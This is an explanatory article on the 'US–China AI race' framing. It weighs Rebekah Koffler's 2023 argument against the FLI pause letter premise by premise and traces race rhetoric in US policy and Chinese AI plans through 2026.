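# The US–China AI race and the claim that Russia and China are joining forces in AI

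## The argument and the 2023 article that states it

The "US–China AI race" is a common name in American politics for the competition between the United States and China to develop and use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). People who use the phrase often describe AI development as a contest between states that one will win and the others will lose, rather than as ordinary commercial or scientific rivalry. This is called race framing. Some of them also count Russia as an opponent, arguing that Moscow and Beijing are joining forces. They usually conclude that the US must not pause, meaning halt or deliberately slow the development of its most capable AI models, because its rivals would carry on without it.

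Rebekah Koffler made the whole argument in a short opinion article for Fox News in spring 2023. Koffler is a former US Defense Intelligence Agency officer and wrote *Putin's Playbook* (2021), about what she takes to be a Russian plan to defeat America. *Author Rebekah Koffler Discusses 'Putin's Playbook'* (Sar, 2022) reports a talk in which she presented the war in Ukraine as that plan unfolding. In a later Fox article, she called the free chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek "a weapon masquerading as a benevolent Google or ChatGPT".

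Her 2023 article includes every step of the argument in some form, and a reader can check the evidence line by line, though it is not the most careful version of the argument.

### The letter Koffler was answering

Koffler was replying to *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, and the press reported on it a week later. According to Fortune (2023), the institute's cofounders include the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn.

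The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to "include all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules, overseen by independent auditors. AI research in general could continue, as could the use of products already on the market.

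Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 or so people to sign the letter. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter also listed Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in the field, and his research centre, Mila, confirmed his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The count has since reached 31,810. The letter leaked before its release, and the institute admitted in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that people had maliciously added the names of others who never signed. According to the same document, the institute's staff drafted the letter after consulting Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations, and everyone else saw the text only when asked to sign it.

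The letter also describes a race, but between companies. Its signatories complained of an "out-of-control race to develop and deploy ever more powerful digital minds" and named no country. Koffler never uses the word "race" in the body of her article, but she clearly describes a competition between states. She treats the pause as a decision for the US alone, writing that "our enemies will not wait".

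The letter called for "all key actors" to take part in a coordinated pause, in which rivals stop together. Koffler attacks a unilateral pause, in which one country stops, and does not address the difference. She still has a point, because the signatories did not explain how anyone would persuade a Chinese laboratory to join or check that it had stopped. If Chinese developers would never join, the coordinated pause would become the unilateral one she attacks, but she gives no argument that they would never join.

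The institute anticipated this objection. It answered that the pause applied only to the largest training efforts, that nobody wins by building an uncontrollable system, and that six months "is not long enough for others to 'catch-up'". It gave no measurement of anyone's lead to support the last claim.

### Frontier models, compute and chips

The signatories did not say how to tell whether a model was more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute suggested using compute, which means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models and, by extension, the amount of calculation those chips perform. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model's output fits the data. The institute wrote that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for the power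 of the resulting model. A pause could therefore apply to every training run above a chosen amount of computation.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but is far behind as of December 2026. Frontier training runs need so much compute that only a few developers can attempt them, which is why the institute could describe its pause as a matter for "a very small pool of actors".

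Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive work as well as capable people do. The institute defined it somewhat more strictly, as systems "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task", and noted that many commercial laboratories have AGI as their stated goal. Superintelligence is AI that does such work far better than people. The institute now campaigns on superintelligence too. A statement of September 2025, with 134,015 signatures, calls for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Since September 2026 the US administration has also used "super intelligence" as a name for AI of every kind, so recent American documents may use the term in that broader sense.

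A model's parameters, also called its weights, are the values set during training, and whoever has them has the model. OpenAI keeps GPT-4's weights private and sells access to the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with the hardware can run the model and adapt it. A Russian company can therefore use a Chinese open-weight model without any agreement or contact with its developer, which makes it hard to say whether the two countries have "cooperated".

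Export controls are legal limits on selling technology abroad, in this debate mainly advanced chips and the machines that make them. Governments can enforce these controls because chips are physical objects that come from a few factories, and officials can count them or stop them at a border. Officials can do very little about an open-weight model once its developer has posted it online.

### Five premises and a conclusion

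Koffler's argument, and the many others like it, comes apart into five premises:

- P1: The US is in a race with China for a decisive prize.
- P2: Russia and China are joining forces in AI.
- P3: This materially strengthens them against the US.
- P4: They will not slow down if the US does.
- P5: Falling behind is worse than the risks a pause would reduce.

The conclusion is that the US should not pause.

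Most of the article supports one half of P1, that China is competing hard in AI. Koffler cites the Chinese government's AI plan of July 2017, which aims for China to lead the world by 2030, and a series of official American warnings. The strongest comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised Congress and the president. In 2021 it judged China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications". This is good evidence that China was competing hard and doing well. For the other half, that the competition has a decisive prize, Koffler offers a 2017 remark by Vladimir Putin and the report that Chinese military thinkers regard AI as a "trump card" weapon. Both are evidence of what people in Moscow and Beijing believe, rather than evidence that such a prize exists.

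She defends P2 with a sentence from Putin and a joint statement, both discussed below. She assumes P3, and makes it harder to defend by conceding that Russia lags behind both China and the US in AI. A reader may wonder what China gains from such a partner. Others have stated P3 outright, including the technology analyst Brandon Weichert in a February 2024 Newsweek opinion article, excerpted on the website of the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy as *The Cold With China Over AI Dominance Is Already Here* (2024). Weichert said that neither country was likely to beat America alone, but that together "they can." Whether he is right depends on what Russia can add.

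In support of P4, Koffler asserts without argument that America's enemies will not wait. Koffler's account of the two national programmes gives P4 some indirect support, because governments with targets for 2030 do not look ready to stop. But those programmes took shape while the US was going at full speed, so they provide little evidence of what Beijing would do if Washington slowed down and asked it to do the same.

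P5 gets the least attention. Koffler allows that a pause "may have benefits" but names none, and she does not discuss the job losses, machine-made propaganda or loss of control that worried the signatories. Against a pause, she cites drone swarms that overwhelm American aircraft carriers, and cyberattacks and false information that cause panic at home, but she never compares these threats with the benefits. The former congressman Adam Kinzinger at least makes the comparison openly. He writes in *We Can't Afford to Flinch* that a world in which China dominates AI "is more dangerous than the technology itself", but he presents this judgement about two very uncertain quantities as plain fact.

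The argument needs some premises more than others, and Koffler argues least for the ones it needs most. It would still hold without P2 and P3, because a race against China alone would give the same reason not to pause. Russia matters only to the extent that it makes the other side stronger and falling behind more harmful. But the argument does need P4 and P5. If China would slow down too, the US would lose no ground by pausing. And if the risks of continuing at full speed are worse than those of second place, losing some ground is the better choice. P1 affects this last comparison, since second place is a disaster only if first place brings a decisive advantage.

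### Her evidence for cooperation

Cooperation between Russia and China takes up one paragraph near the top of the article and part of a sentence at the end. Nearly everything in between describes two separate national programmes. The part on China covers surveillance software that compiles a file on each resident, two military research centres for AI and unmanned systems, and a strategy of leapfrogging the US instead of following its path. It does not mention Russia. The part on Russia covers the national AI strategy that Putin approved in October 2019, work on drones that destroy other drones, and a doctrine of "controlled chaos" for keeping Washington out of a conflict. It mentions China once, as a country that is ahead.

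That leaves a sentence that Putin spoke in Moscow on 21 March 2023, during a state visit by the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. He said that by combining their strengths, the two countries "can become world leaders" in AI, cyber security and information technology. Koffler accurately quotes the Kremlin's English version, which is available in Eurasia Review's *Statements By President Of Russia Putin and President Of China Xi*. The Russian state news agency's own translation, in TASS's *Russia and China can become world leaders in IT and artificial intelligence*, differs slightly, with "rich scientific potentials" in place of a "wealth of research capacity" and "network security" in place of "cyber security", but it also uses "can become".

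Putin was describing a possibility when he said "can become", and in the Kremlin's version the preceding sentence begins "We propose". He announced no joint laboratory, budget or model. He gave no figures for AI, though he gave them for almost everything else on the agenda: $185 billion of trade in 2022, a package of 80 investment projects worth around $165 billion, at least 98 billion cubic metres of gas for China by 2030, and 6,500 Russian students at Chinese universities. Xi, who spoke next, talked about coordination and practical cooperation in general and did not mention AI.

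Koffler's other evidence is the joint statement that the two presidents signed the same day, which she says "highlighted" cooperation on AI. This overstates AI's prominence. In the English text attached to Dai and Nebenzia's *Letter dated 28 March 2023*, AI is one item in a list with the internet of things, 5G networks and the digital and low-carbon economies, and it appears again only in a sentence on regulation. Her account of the politics of the visit is better supported. OSW (2023), a Warsaw research centre on Russia and its neighbours, also read the statement as a bid by Beijing to lead a new international order with Moscow as its main partner.

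At the end of the article, Koffler writes that Russia and China "plan to join forces" in AI. A public proposal by one president and a line in a document with both presidents' names on it are thin but sufficient evidence of a plan. P2 in its full form is that the two countries are already joining forces, and she has no evidence of that.

### "The ruler of the world"

The other Putin quotation in the article is much more famous. In Koffler's version, Putin proclaimed in 2017 that "whichever country becomes the leader in artificial intelligence" will rule the world. Harvard International Review's *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution in an Unprepared World*, from spring 2023, also uses the quotation to introduce the theme of international competition, as many other writers have.

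Putin was speaking in a televised lesson on 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, which the Kremlin expected more than a million pupils to watch. The Kremlin's English transcript, *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), contains only his opening remarks. In them he told the children that competition between countries was fierce and that some rivals had better technology, but he did not mention AI. The wording of his famous line therefore comes from news reports.

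The 2017 quotations of Putin's remark agree closely with one another but differ slightly from Koffler's. The Associated Press report *Putin* (2017) has "the one who becomes the leader in this sphere". The Russian state broadcaster RT, as quoted in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017), has "whoever". The word "country" also appears in 2017, but in journalists' own summaries. Fox Business, in *Russia's Putin*, wrote of "the country that masters" the technology, and a GantNews report used similar wording. Koffler's version looks like a paraphrase presented as a quotation. The change is small, and Putin may well have had states in mind, but "whoever" could also mean a company or a group of countries, while "whichever country" makes the remark describe exactly the kind of race she has in view.

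Putin then told the pupils that "it would be strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position", in the Associated Press translation, and that if Russia came to lead in AI it would share its know-how with the whole world, as it did with nuclear technology. Three days later, Meyer was already correcting reports by what he called "more excitable outlets" that Russia meant to take over the world with AI. In context, the line is a warning against letting anyone win. But in the same appearance Putin also predicted that countries would fight future wars with drones, and that the side with the better drones would win.

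Putin's promise to share deserves little weight. A president whose country is nowhere near the lead gives up little by making it, and those who expect to lose a race have good reason to speak against monopolies. Putin was still doing so six years later, when he told a Moscow conference in late 2023 that foreign dominance of AI was "unacceptable and dangerous". GZERO Media reported the speech alongside a count of significant machine-learning systems in which the US had 16, Britain eight, China three and Russia one.

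Putin's remark is weak support for P1 in any translation. It shows that he thought AI was important, or wanted Russian schoolchildren to think so. Whether AI could let the winner of a race rule everyone else depends on how the technology develops and spreads, and Putin is not an authority on that.

His later speeches are also hard to reconcile with P2. In November 2025, he told another Moscow conference that Russia must have a complete range of its own generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, because "we cannot allow critical dependence on foreign systems" (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear energy can power Russia's AI, says Putin*). Taken at face value, that rules out relying on Chinese systems as well as American ones.

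## What "race" means and how it entered US policy

Whether P1, the claim that the US is in a race with China for a decisive prize, is true depends on what the two countries are racing for. American officials and commentators use "race" for at least four contests, which differ in what the winner gets and what happens to the country that comes second.

### Four contests

In an arms race, rivals build weapons in response to each other. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) writes that the idea became prominent in the late 19th century, when Britain and its European competitors were building ever more powerful warships. It returned with German rearmament in the 1930s and with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s. Governments could judge who was ahead by counting ships or missiles. A country wins an arms race by gaining enough advantage to defeat its rival or make it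 back down. The country in second place is in danger, but it can still deter a stronger rival. In the 1950s the Soviet Union had far fewer nuclear weapons than the US, but enough to make an American attack very risky.

In a general technology competition, companies and countries constantly try to develop better products and use them more productively than others do. Lewis would measure it by revenue and market share for companies, and by national income and market share for countries. It has no finish line, and the country in second place still gets most of the benefits because it can buy or copy the technology. Japan and Germany became rich without leading the world in software. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, sees higher stakes because it thinks the US and China want different world orders and AI increases a country's power to shape the one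 that emerges. Even then, the country in second place would still have some influence, though less than the leader.

The prize in a race to AGI is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of race framing, three ideas became popular in Washington after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would seize lasting dominance. Whether a lead lasts depends largely on how suddenly AGI arrives. If AI improves gradually, a country that is a few months behind gets nearly the same abilities a few months later, so the leader would have to do something irreversible in the meantime, such as disarming its rivals, to make its dominance last. But if an AGI can quickly design much better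 successors, a lead of a few months could grow until the country in second place can never catch up.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology, as distinct from its invention. A country wins a contest over diffusion if the rest of the world uses its technology. David Sacks, formerly President Donald Trump's "AI czar", said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The stack is everything from chips and data centres to models and applications. The winner earns most of the revenue, has the most say over technical standards and can threaten to cut customers off. The loser keeps its home market and any foreign sales it can get. Customers can switch supplier later, though this may be expensive.

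Only the race to AGI has the decisive prize that P1 requires. Koffler's evidence for P1 is mostly about general technology competition or, in the case of the "trump card" weapon, an arms race. Losing either would harm the US, but a country that falls behind can usually catch up, so these competitions give a weaker reason to accept the risks of developing AI at full speed.

### A chatbot and a drone

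Suppose an American company sells a chatbot to banks in Brazil, and a Chinese company offers them a cheaper one. This is a contest over diffusion, and also ordinary technology competition, because the companies are competing for revenue. It is not an arms race, because nobody builds a weapon in response to the sale. It affects the race to AGI only indirectly, because the winning company can spend the revenue on training a better model. If the Chinese company wins every bank in Brazil, the American company loses those customers and Brazil comes to depend on a Chinese supplier. The US government would dislike this, but could defend the country as well as before.

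Autonomous drones, which find and attack targets without a human operator, fit the idea of an arms race much better. If one army deploys thousands of them, its rivals will build their own, along with weapons to shoot them down. But no army needs AGI for this. The software has to run on a small computer inside the drone, and the number of drones depends on factories, motors and batteries. A country could win the race to AGI and still have too few drones, at least for a while.

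The difference matters for Koffler's argument because she cites drone swarms as a reason not to pause. Drone software is far smaller than GPT-4, so the Pentagon could have kept developing it throughout the pause the 2023 letter proposed.

Other cases are harder to classify because the same model can be both a product and a weapon. A chatbot that can break into a bank's or an army's computers belongs in an arms race as well as in a contest over diffusion. In June 2026 the White House banned two models from the American company Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because officials feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that officials had to use export control law because the US has no safety law specific to AI.

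### How often the press describes a race

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have tried to measure how common race framing is. For a study called *Mainframes*, they searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in the news agency Reuters, the military news site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. They looked for a single frame, "AI competition", which covers any description of AI development as a race between two or more governments or companies, including phrases such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". They also recorded whether each writer used the frame to explain the state of the world, used it to call for change, or criticised it.

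The number of articles with the competition frame grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before China published its plan. Writers used the frame more often to explain than to call for change. In the US, the people most often associated with those calls came from technology companies, the Senate and the Department of Defense. Elsewhere, they came mainly from the French and Russian governments.

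*Mainframes* covered only the competition frame. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) added three more: "economic gold rush" (AI will create great wealth), "world without work" (AI will replace human workers) and "killer robots" (weapons will choose their own targets). They collected 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020, found 125,567 that mentioned AI, and searched for key terms. For the competition frame, a term such as "battle", "rivalry" or "arms race" had to appear within 20 characters of the mention of AI.

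| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Occurrences in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

Competition was easily the most common of the four. But only 2.6% of the AI articles used any of them, and many of the rest were plain financial reporting. Imbrie and colleagues found that specialist outlets such as Defense One and Foreign Affairs had become more varied in how they wrote about AI, while outlets for general readers had converged on competition. The researchers worried that this convergence would make it harder for countries to agree on standards and safety testing.

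These figures are a poor measure of how often people described a race between the US and China. The search also picked up mentions of business rivalry, and about 30% of the occurrences of the competition frame came from PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases. The search would also miss an article about a race if the key words were more than 20 characters apart.

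Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, instead sampled 300,000 words from politicians, civil servants, industry, campaigners, academics and the public in the EU, the UK and the US. Race and war were among the four dominant frames. The methods are too different for a direct comparison, but people who argue about AI policy probably use race language much more than the press does as a whole.

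### Objections to "arms race"

Much of the early criticism targeted the phrase "arms race". Justin Sherman wrote an essay against it for the think tank New America. According to a summary by HSToday, a homeland security news site, he thought the phrase too "winner-takes-all" because it implies that one country will gain enormously while the other loses entirely. He argued that the American and Chinese AI industries actually depend on each other. He also objected that people who talk of an arms race treat AI as one thing, when it is really several very different technologies. He still accepted that the competition was real and that AI would add to the power of states.

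Pascal and Hwang (2019) wrote *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* in response to Andrew Yang, who had said in a Democratic presidential debate that the US was potentially losing "the AI arms race to China". They asked what the two countries were racing toward and found it far from clear what "winning" would be. They also thought the phrase did harm, because governments that believe in an arms race are less willing to share data and software for problems such as pandemics. They wanted the US to talk to China and Russia about AI safety and the use of AI in nuclear command, while staying ahead in military and intelligence applications.

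Later events have weakened part of this case. Pascal and Hwang said that AI was not a strategic weapon and would probably "only incrementally improve" existing military systems for the foreseeable future. Lewis similarly calls AI a software tool that is "not easily made lethal". In 2026, however, the US government used export controls against two commercial models because it was worried about what they could do to computer networks.

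The question of what winning means has held up better. Lewis points out that there are so many statistics about AI that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants", and this is still true of recent figures. Someone who wants to show that the US is comfortably ahead can cite Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, who writes in Foreign Affairs that American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10%. Someone who wants to raise the alarm can cite a US Commerce Department estimate, reported in Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* from May 2026, that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was only about eight months behind the American frontier.

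Lewis accepts that the two countries are competing. He writes that China believes it must surpass the US, that the US now sees a need to respond, and that neither is willing to compromise. But most of the competition is between dozens of private companies seeking profit, so he considers it closer to business rivalry than to two states stockpiling weapons. This describes the chatbot market well, but it fits military drones less well, since companies build them because armies order them. His preferred measures, revenue and market share, would also be of little use in a race to AGI, because a laboratory could get there first without having the most customers.

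### From China's plan to the 2021 commission

When China published its AI plan in July 2017, some people in the US military and Silicon Valley scoffed, according to *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and chair of a Pentagon advisory board, took it seriously. In a talk that November, transcribed in CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he said the plan was for China to catch up by 2020, be better than the US by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. He compared the moment to 1957, when the Soviet satellite Sputnik shocked the US into creating NASA. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, drew the same comparison in Breaking Defense's *Our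 Artificial Intelligence Sputnik Moment Is Now* (2017).

The headline of Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) overstated Schmidt's warning by presenting a Chinese target as his own forecast. According to the transcript, he expected the American lead to last about five years, after which the two countries would "possibly" be level. He found it hard to see how China could have overtaken the US by then. Defense One also reported that he disliked the term "arms race", partly because it defined AI as a weapon. He asked for more money for basic research, which the Trump administration was proposing to cut, and easier immigration for scientists, including Iranians.

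The administration soon set up a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, and FedScoop's *White House announces creation of Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* opened with "Watch out China". In September 2018 Will Hurd and Robin Kelly, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House subcommittee on information technology, called for a plan to keep the US in the lead. Axios' *Sounding an AI alarm in Congress over China* (2018) described the two countries as already "in a race to reap the technology's economic and military rewards".

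The same year, Congress used a defence bill to create the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), with Schmidt as chairman. Koffler took her line about China as "an AI peer" from the commission's final report of March 2021. The Washington Times (2021) quoted the report's statement that "we must win the AI competition".

But the commissioners mostly had a general technology competition in mind. NSCAI's *Final Report* (2021) says the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon", because AI is not a single breakthrough. In NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, they expected the country with the most resilient and productive economy to lead the world. Their recommendations were correspondingly limited. They thought the US could compete "without ending collaborative AI research and severing all technology commerce", as Klein reported in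 the South China Morning Post. They wanted the US to stay two generations ahead of China in chip manufacturing, according to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021).

### Chip controls and the race to AGI

Eighteen months later, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, called for more than a fixed lead. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said that the US had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" in certain key technologies, but that it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Three weeks after the speech, in October 2022, the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

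Under the old goal, officials could check whether the US was two generations ahead and relax if it was. They can never meet the new goal of the largest possible lead, so any slowdown counts as a loss, however far behind the rival is.

Transformer attributes Biden's strategy partly to the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. This fits the later years better than 2022, when Sullivan's speech did not mention AGI and reflected the concerns of a general technology competition that included an arms race. Sullivan described computing, biotechnology and clean energy as "force multipliers" for technology as a whole, and called leadership in each of them essential to national security. He also said sanctions had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers in military equipment, and concluded that export controls could wear down an enemy's forces as well as preserve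 a lead.

ChatGPT was released a month after the controls, and AGI then became more prominent. By January 2025, Axios reporters quoted in Transformer were writing that the Biden team had calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

The clearest official call for a race to AGI came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. The first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations*, published in November 2024, was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission recommended that Congress let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and provide the funding. It also recommended that the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

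In one sentence, the commissioners defined AGI both as AI that is at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and as AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task. The second description is closer to superintelligence. Martina and Tong (2024) noted in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* that the commission gave no specific investment strategy.

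The historical comparison does not support the idea that the race has a decisive prize either. The Manhattan Project gave the US a monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but not lasting dominance over the Soviet Union, which built its own. AGI might be different, because it could help its owner develop even better AI. But that argument depends on how quickly AI can improve itself, and the history of the atomic bomb provides no evidence for it.

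### From restricting chips to exporting the stack

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration proposed the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of rules to control who could buy advanced computing power anywhere in the world. American allies objected, according to CNAS (2025). Trump rescinded the framework and announced large AI deals with Gulf states.

Trump's AI Action Plan followed in July. Its opening, quoted by Asia Times, describes the US as being "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It says the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan then compares this race to the space race, a comparison the 2021 commissioners had rejected. The full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), proposes exporting American hardware, models, software and standards to every country willing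 to join "America's AI alliance". It says those countries would turn to US rivals if the US did not meet their demand for AI.

Trump signed an order on exports of American AI technology on the day the plan came out. The Commerce Department was to choose packages of this technology, from hardware to applications for schools and farms, as described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025). The government could then support the packages with loans and guarantees.

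Both administrations wanted to beat China, but they disagreed about the effect of selling it advanced chips. If the goal is to reach AGI first, selling these chips to a Chinese laboratory helps a rival, and Washington should block the sale. But if the goal is for the world to run on American technology, the sale serves that goal, and blocking it gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have more reason to build its own. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". According to Transformer, several other senior officials also doubt that AGI is near, which makes the case for restricting China's chip supply much weaker.

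Trump kept restrictions, however. The Action Plan also called for denying compute to adversaries, verifying the location of exported chips and extending export controls to components of chipmaking machines. *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that in June 2026 the administration still had strict controls on advanced chips for China but had avoided the blanket bans of the Biden years. Exporting to friends while restricting rivals is consistent, but the more chips the US sends abroad, the more work officials must do to keep them from reaching China.

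The idea of a decisive lead also persists. JPMorganChase describes the American approach as a bet that frontier capability brings "unassailable strategic advantage", and the Chinese approach as a bet on adoption and scale.

### Officials and members of Congress in 2026

Politicians in both parties support framing AI as a race. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont dissented in April 2026, when he brought American and Chinese researchers together to discuss the "existential threat" of AI and called on Washington to collaborate with Beijing. He worried that AI could become smarter than people and operate outside their control.

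One of his guests, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing, called the US–China race an "inaccurate narrative", as reported in Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*. He then described "a global race" to develop the best safe and reliable model. He accepted that the geopolitical rivalry was real, but wanted "safe zones" where the two countries could work together on AI safety.

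Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the US "set the global standard". This argument about diffusion does not answer Sanders. If people cannot control a very capable AI system, it matters little which country's standards its developers followed. American standards would help only if they were stricter or better than the alternatives, which Bessent did not claim.

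The next month, Trump postponed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily share advanced models with the government before release. He told reporters he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. He signed a similar order less than two weeks later, so in this case the race only delayed a safety measure. Trump and Xi also agreed in May to hold formal talks on AI.

In June, Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us", as Seth reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). He ranked this risk above safety and job losses. He was asserting P5, and he gave no more support for it than Koffler did.

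Two days later, Senator Jim Banks and Representative Brian Mast, both Republicans, spoke at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. Banks said AI was an economic race, a national security race and "a moral race", and the US could not afford to lose to its "biggest adversary". Mast called America "the superhero" and China the "supervillain".

Mast also gave one of the more specific arguments for why a small lead matters. If the US has a model that can find security holes six days before China has one, it can use those days to close the holes, whereas China could use the same lead to attack. This is a plausible account of how a short lead could do real harm, but it describes an arms race in software that starts again with each new model, so a country that loses one round can win the next. A six-day lead would be decisive only if the attacker could use it to do so much damage that its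 victim could never recover.

Congress is often more restrictive than the White House on chips. Democratic Senator Chris Coons urged the administration in May not to give China access to Nvidia's most advanced chips. Banks described the task as a "dual mandate" to win the race while dealing with security problems.

In September 2026, after the heads of several leading AI companies had called for a coordinated slowdown, Trump summarized the argument as "Whoever wins AI, wins." The remark could apply to any of the four contests.

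## Whether China is running the same race

P1 is true only if China wants the decisive prize that Americans fear losing and is close enough to have a chance of winning it. China could meet one condition without the other. It might want AGI badly but be years from building it, or be months away but mostly interested in factory robots.

### The "fiction" thesis

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a University of Cambridge professor who studies the risks of frontier AI, doubts that China is competing for this prize at all. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win", he writes in his essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). He finds only one side telling the strong version of the race story, in which the winner gains lasting dominance. He concludes that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted nearly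 all of that story, as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). He thinks there is a real race to AGI, but mostly among American companies.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's word "fiction" is stronger than his argument requires. He accepts that the US and China compete in AI, and he thinks it plausible that AI will at some point become capable enough for the leader to keep its advantage indefinitely. But he denies that China is trying to win that lasting advantage.

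He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy, gave their reasons in an article for The Wire China. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent. They think today's methods are a promising step towards it but probably not enough. The top leaders have not made AGI a national target, and there is no sign of a huge state project to build it. The leaders mainly want AI to help the economy move away from cheap exports.

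Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that many of the people who promote the race story gain from it. In an early example reported by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Such motives are a good reason to check the claim, but it may still be true. Transformer's article is not independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, because it is largely based on a paper he co-wrote.

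### What the Chinese plans contain

The most detailed statement of China's AI strategy is the AI+ initiative of August 2025, which does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. Its purpose is to get AI into industry, science and public services, mainly to help the economy and cope with demographic problems. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, who is at the Asia Society, describes targets of 70% and later 90% adoption. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and Graylin's interviewer, James Lindsay, pointed out that it is hard to say anybody won the electricity race.

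The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026, sets priorities until 2030. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of short expert comments, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one in 2021. But Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country with so many leading models.

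China's 15th Five-Year Plan covers AGI in one clause. After encouraging work on AI agents, robots and swarms, the drafters add that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as translated in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. That post points out that the clause is less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from a newsletter on AI safety in China, notes that the term had not appeared in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a 2023 meeting of the Politburo, the party's top leadership. The newsletter's writers think the drafters chose "explore" out of caution, since it commits them to no date or particular method.

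The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), can also mean "general-purpose AI", which in English usually refers to a system with many uses, such as ChatGPT. The first two characters mean "general" or "general-purpose", and the last four mean "artificial intelligence". Readers have to decide from the context which meaning the writer intends.

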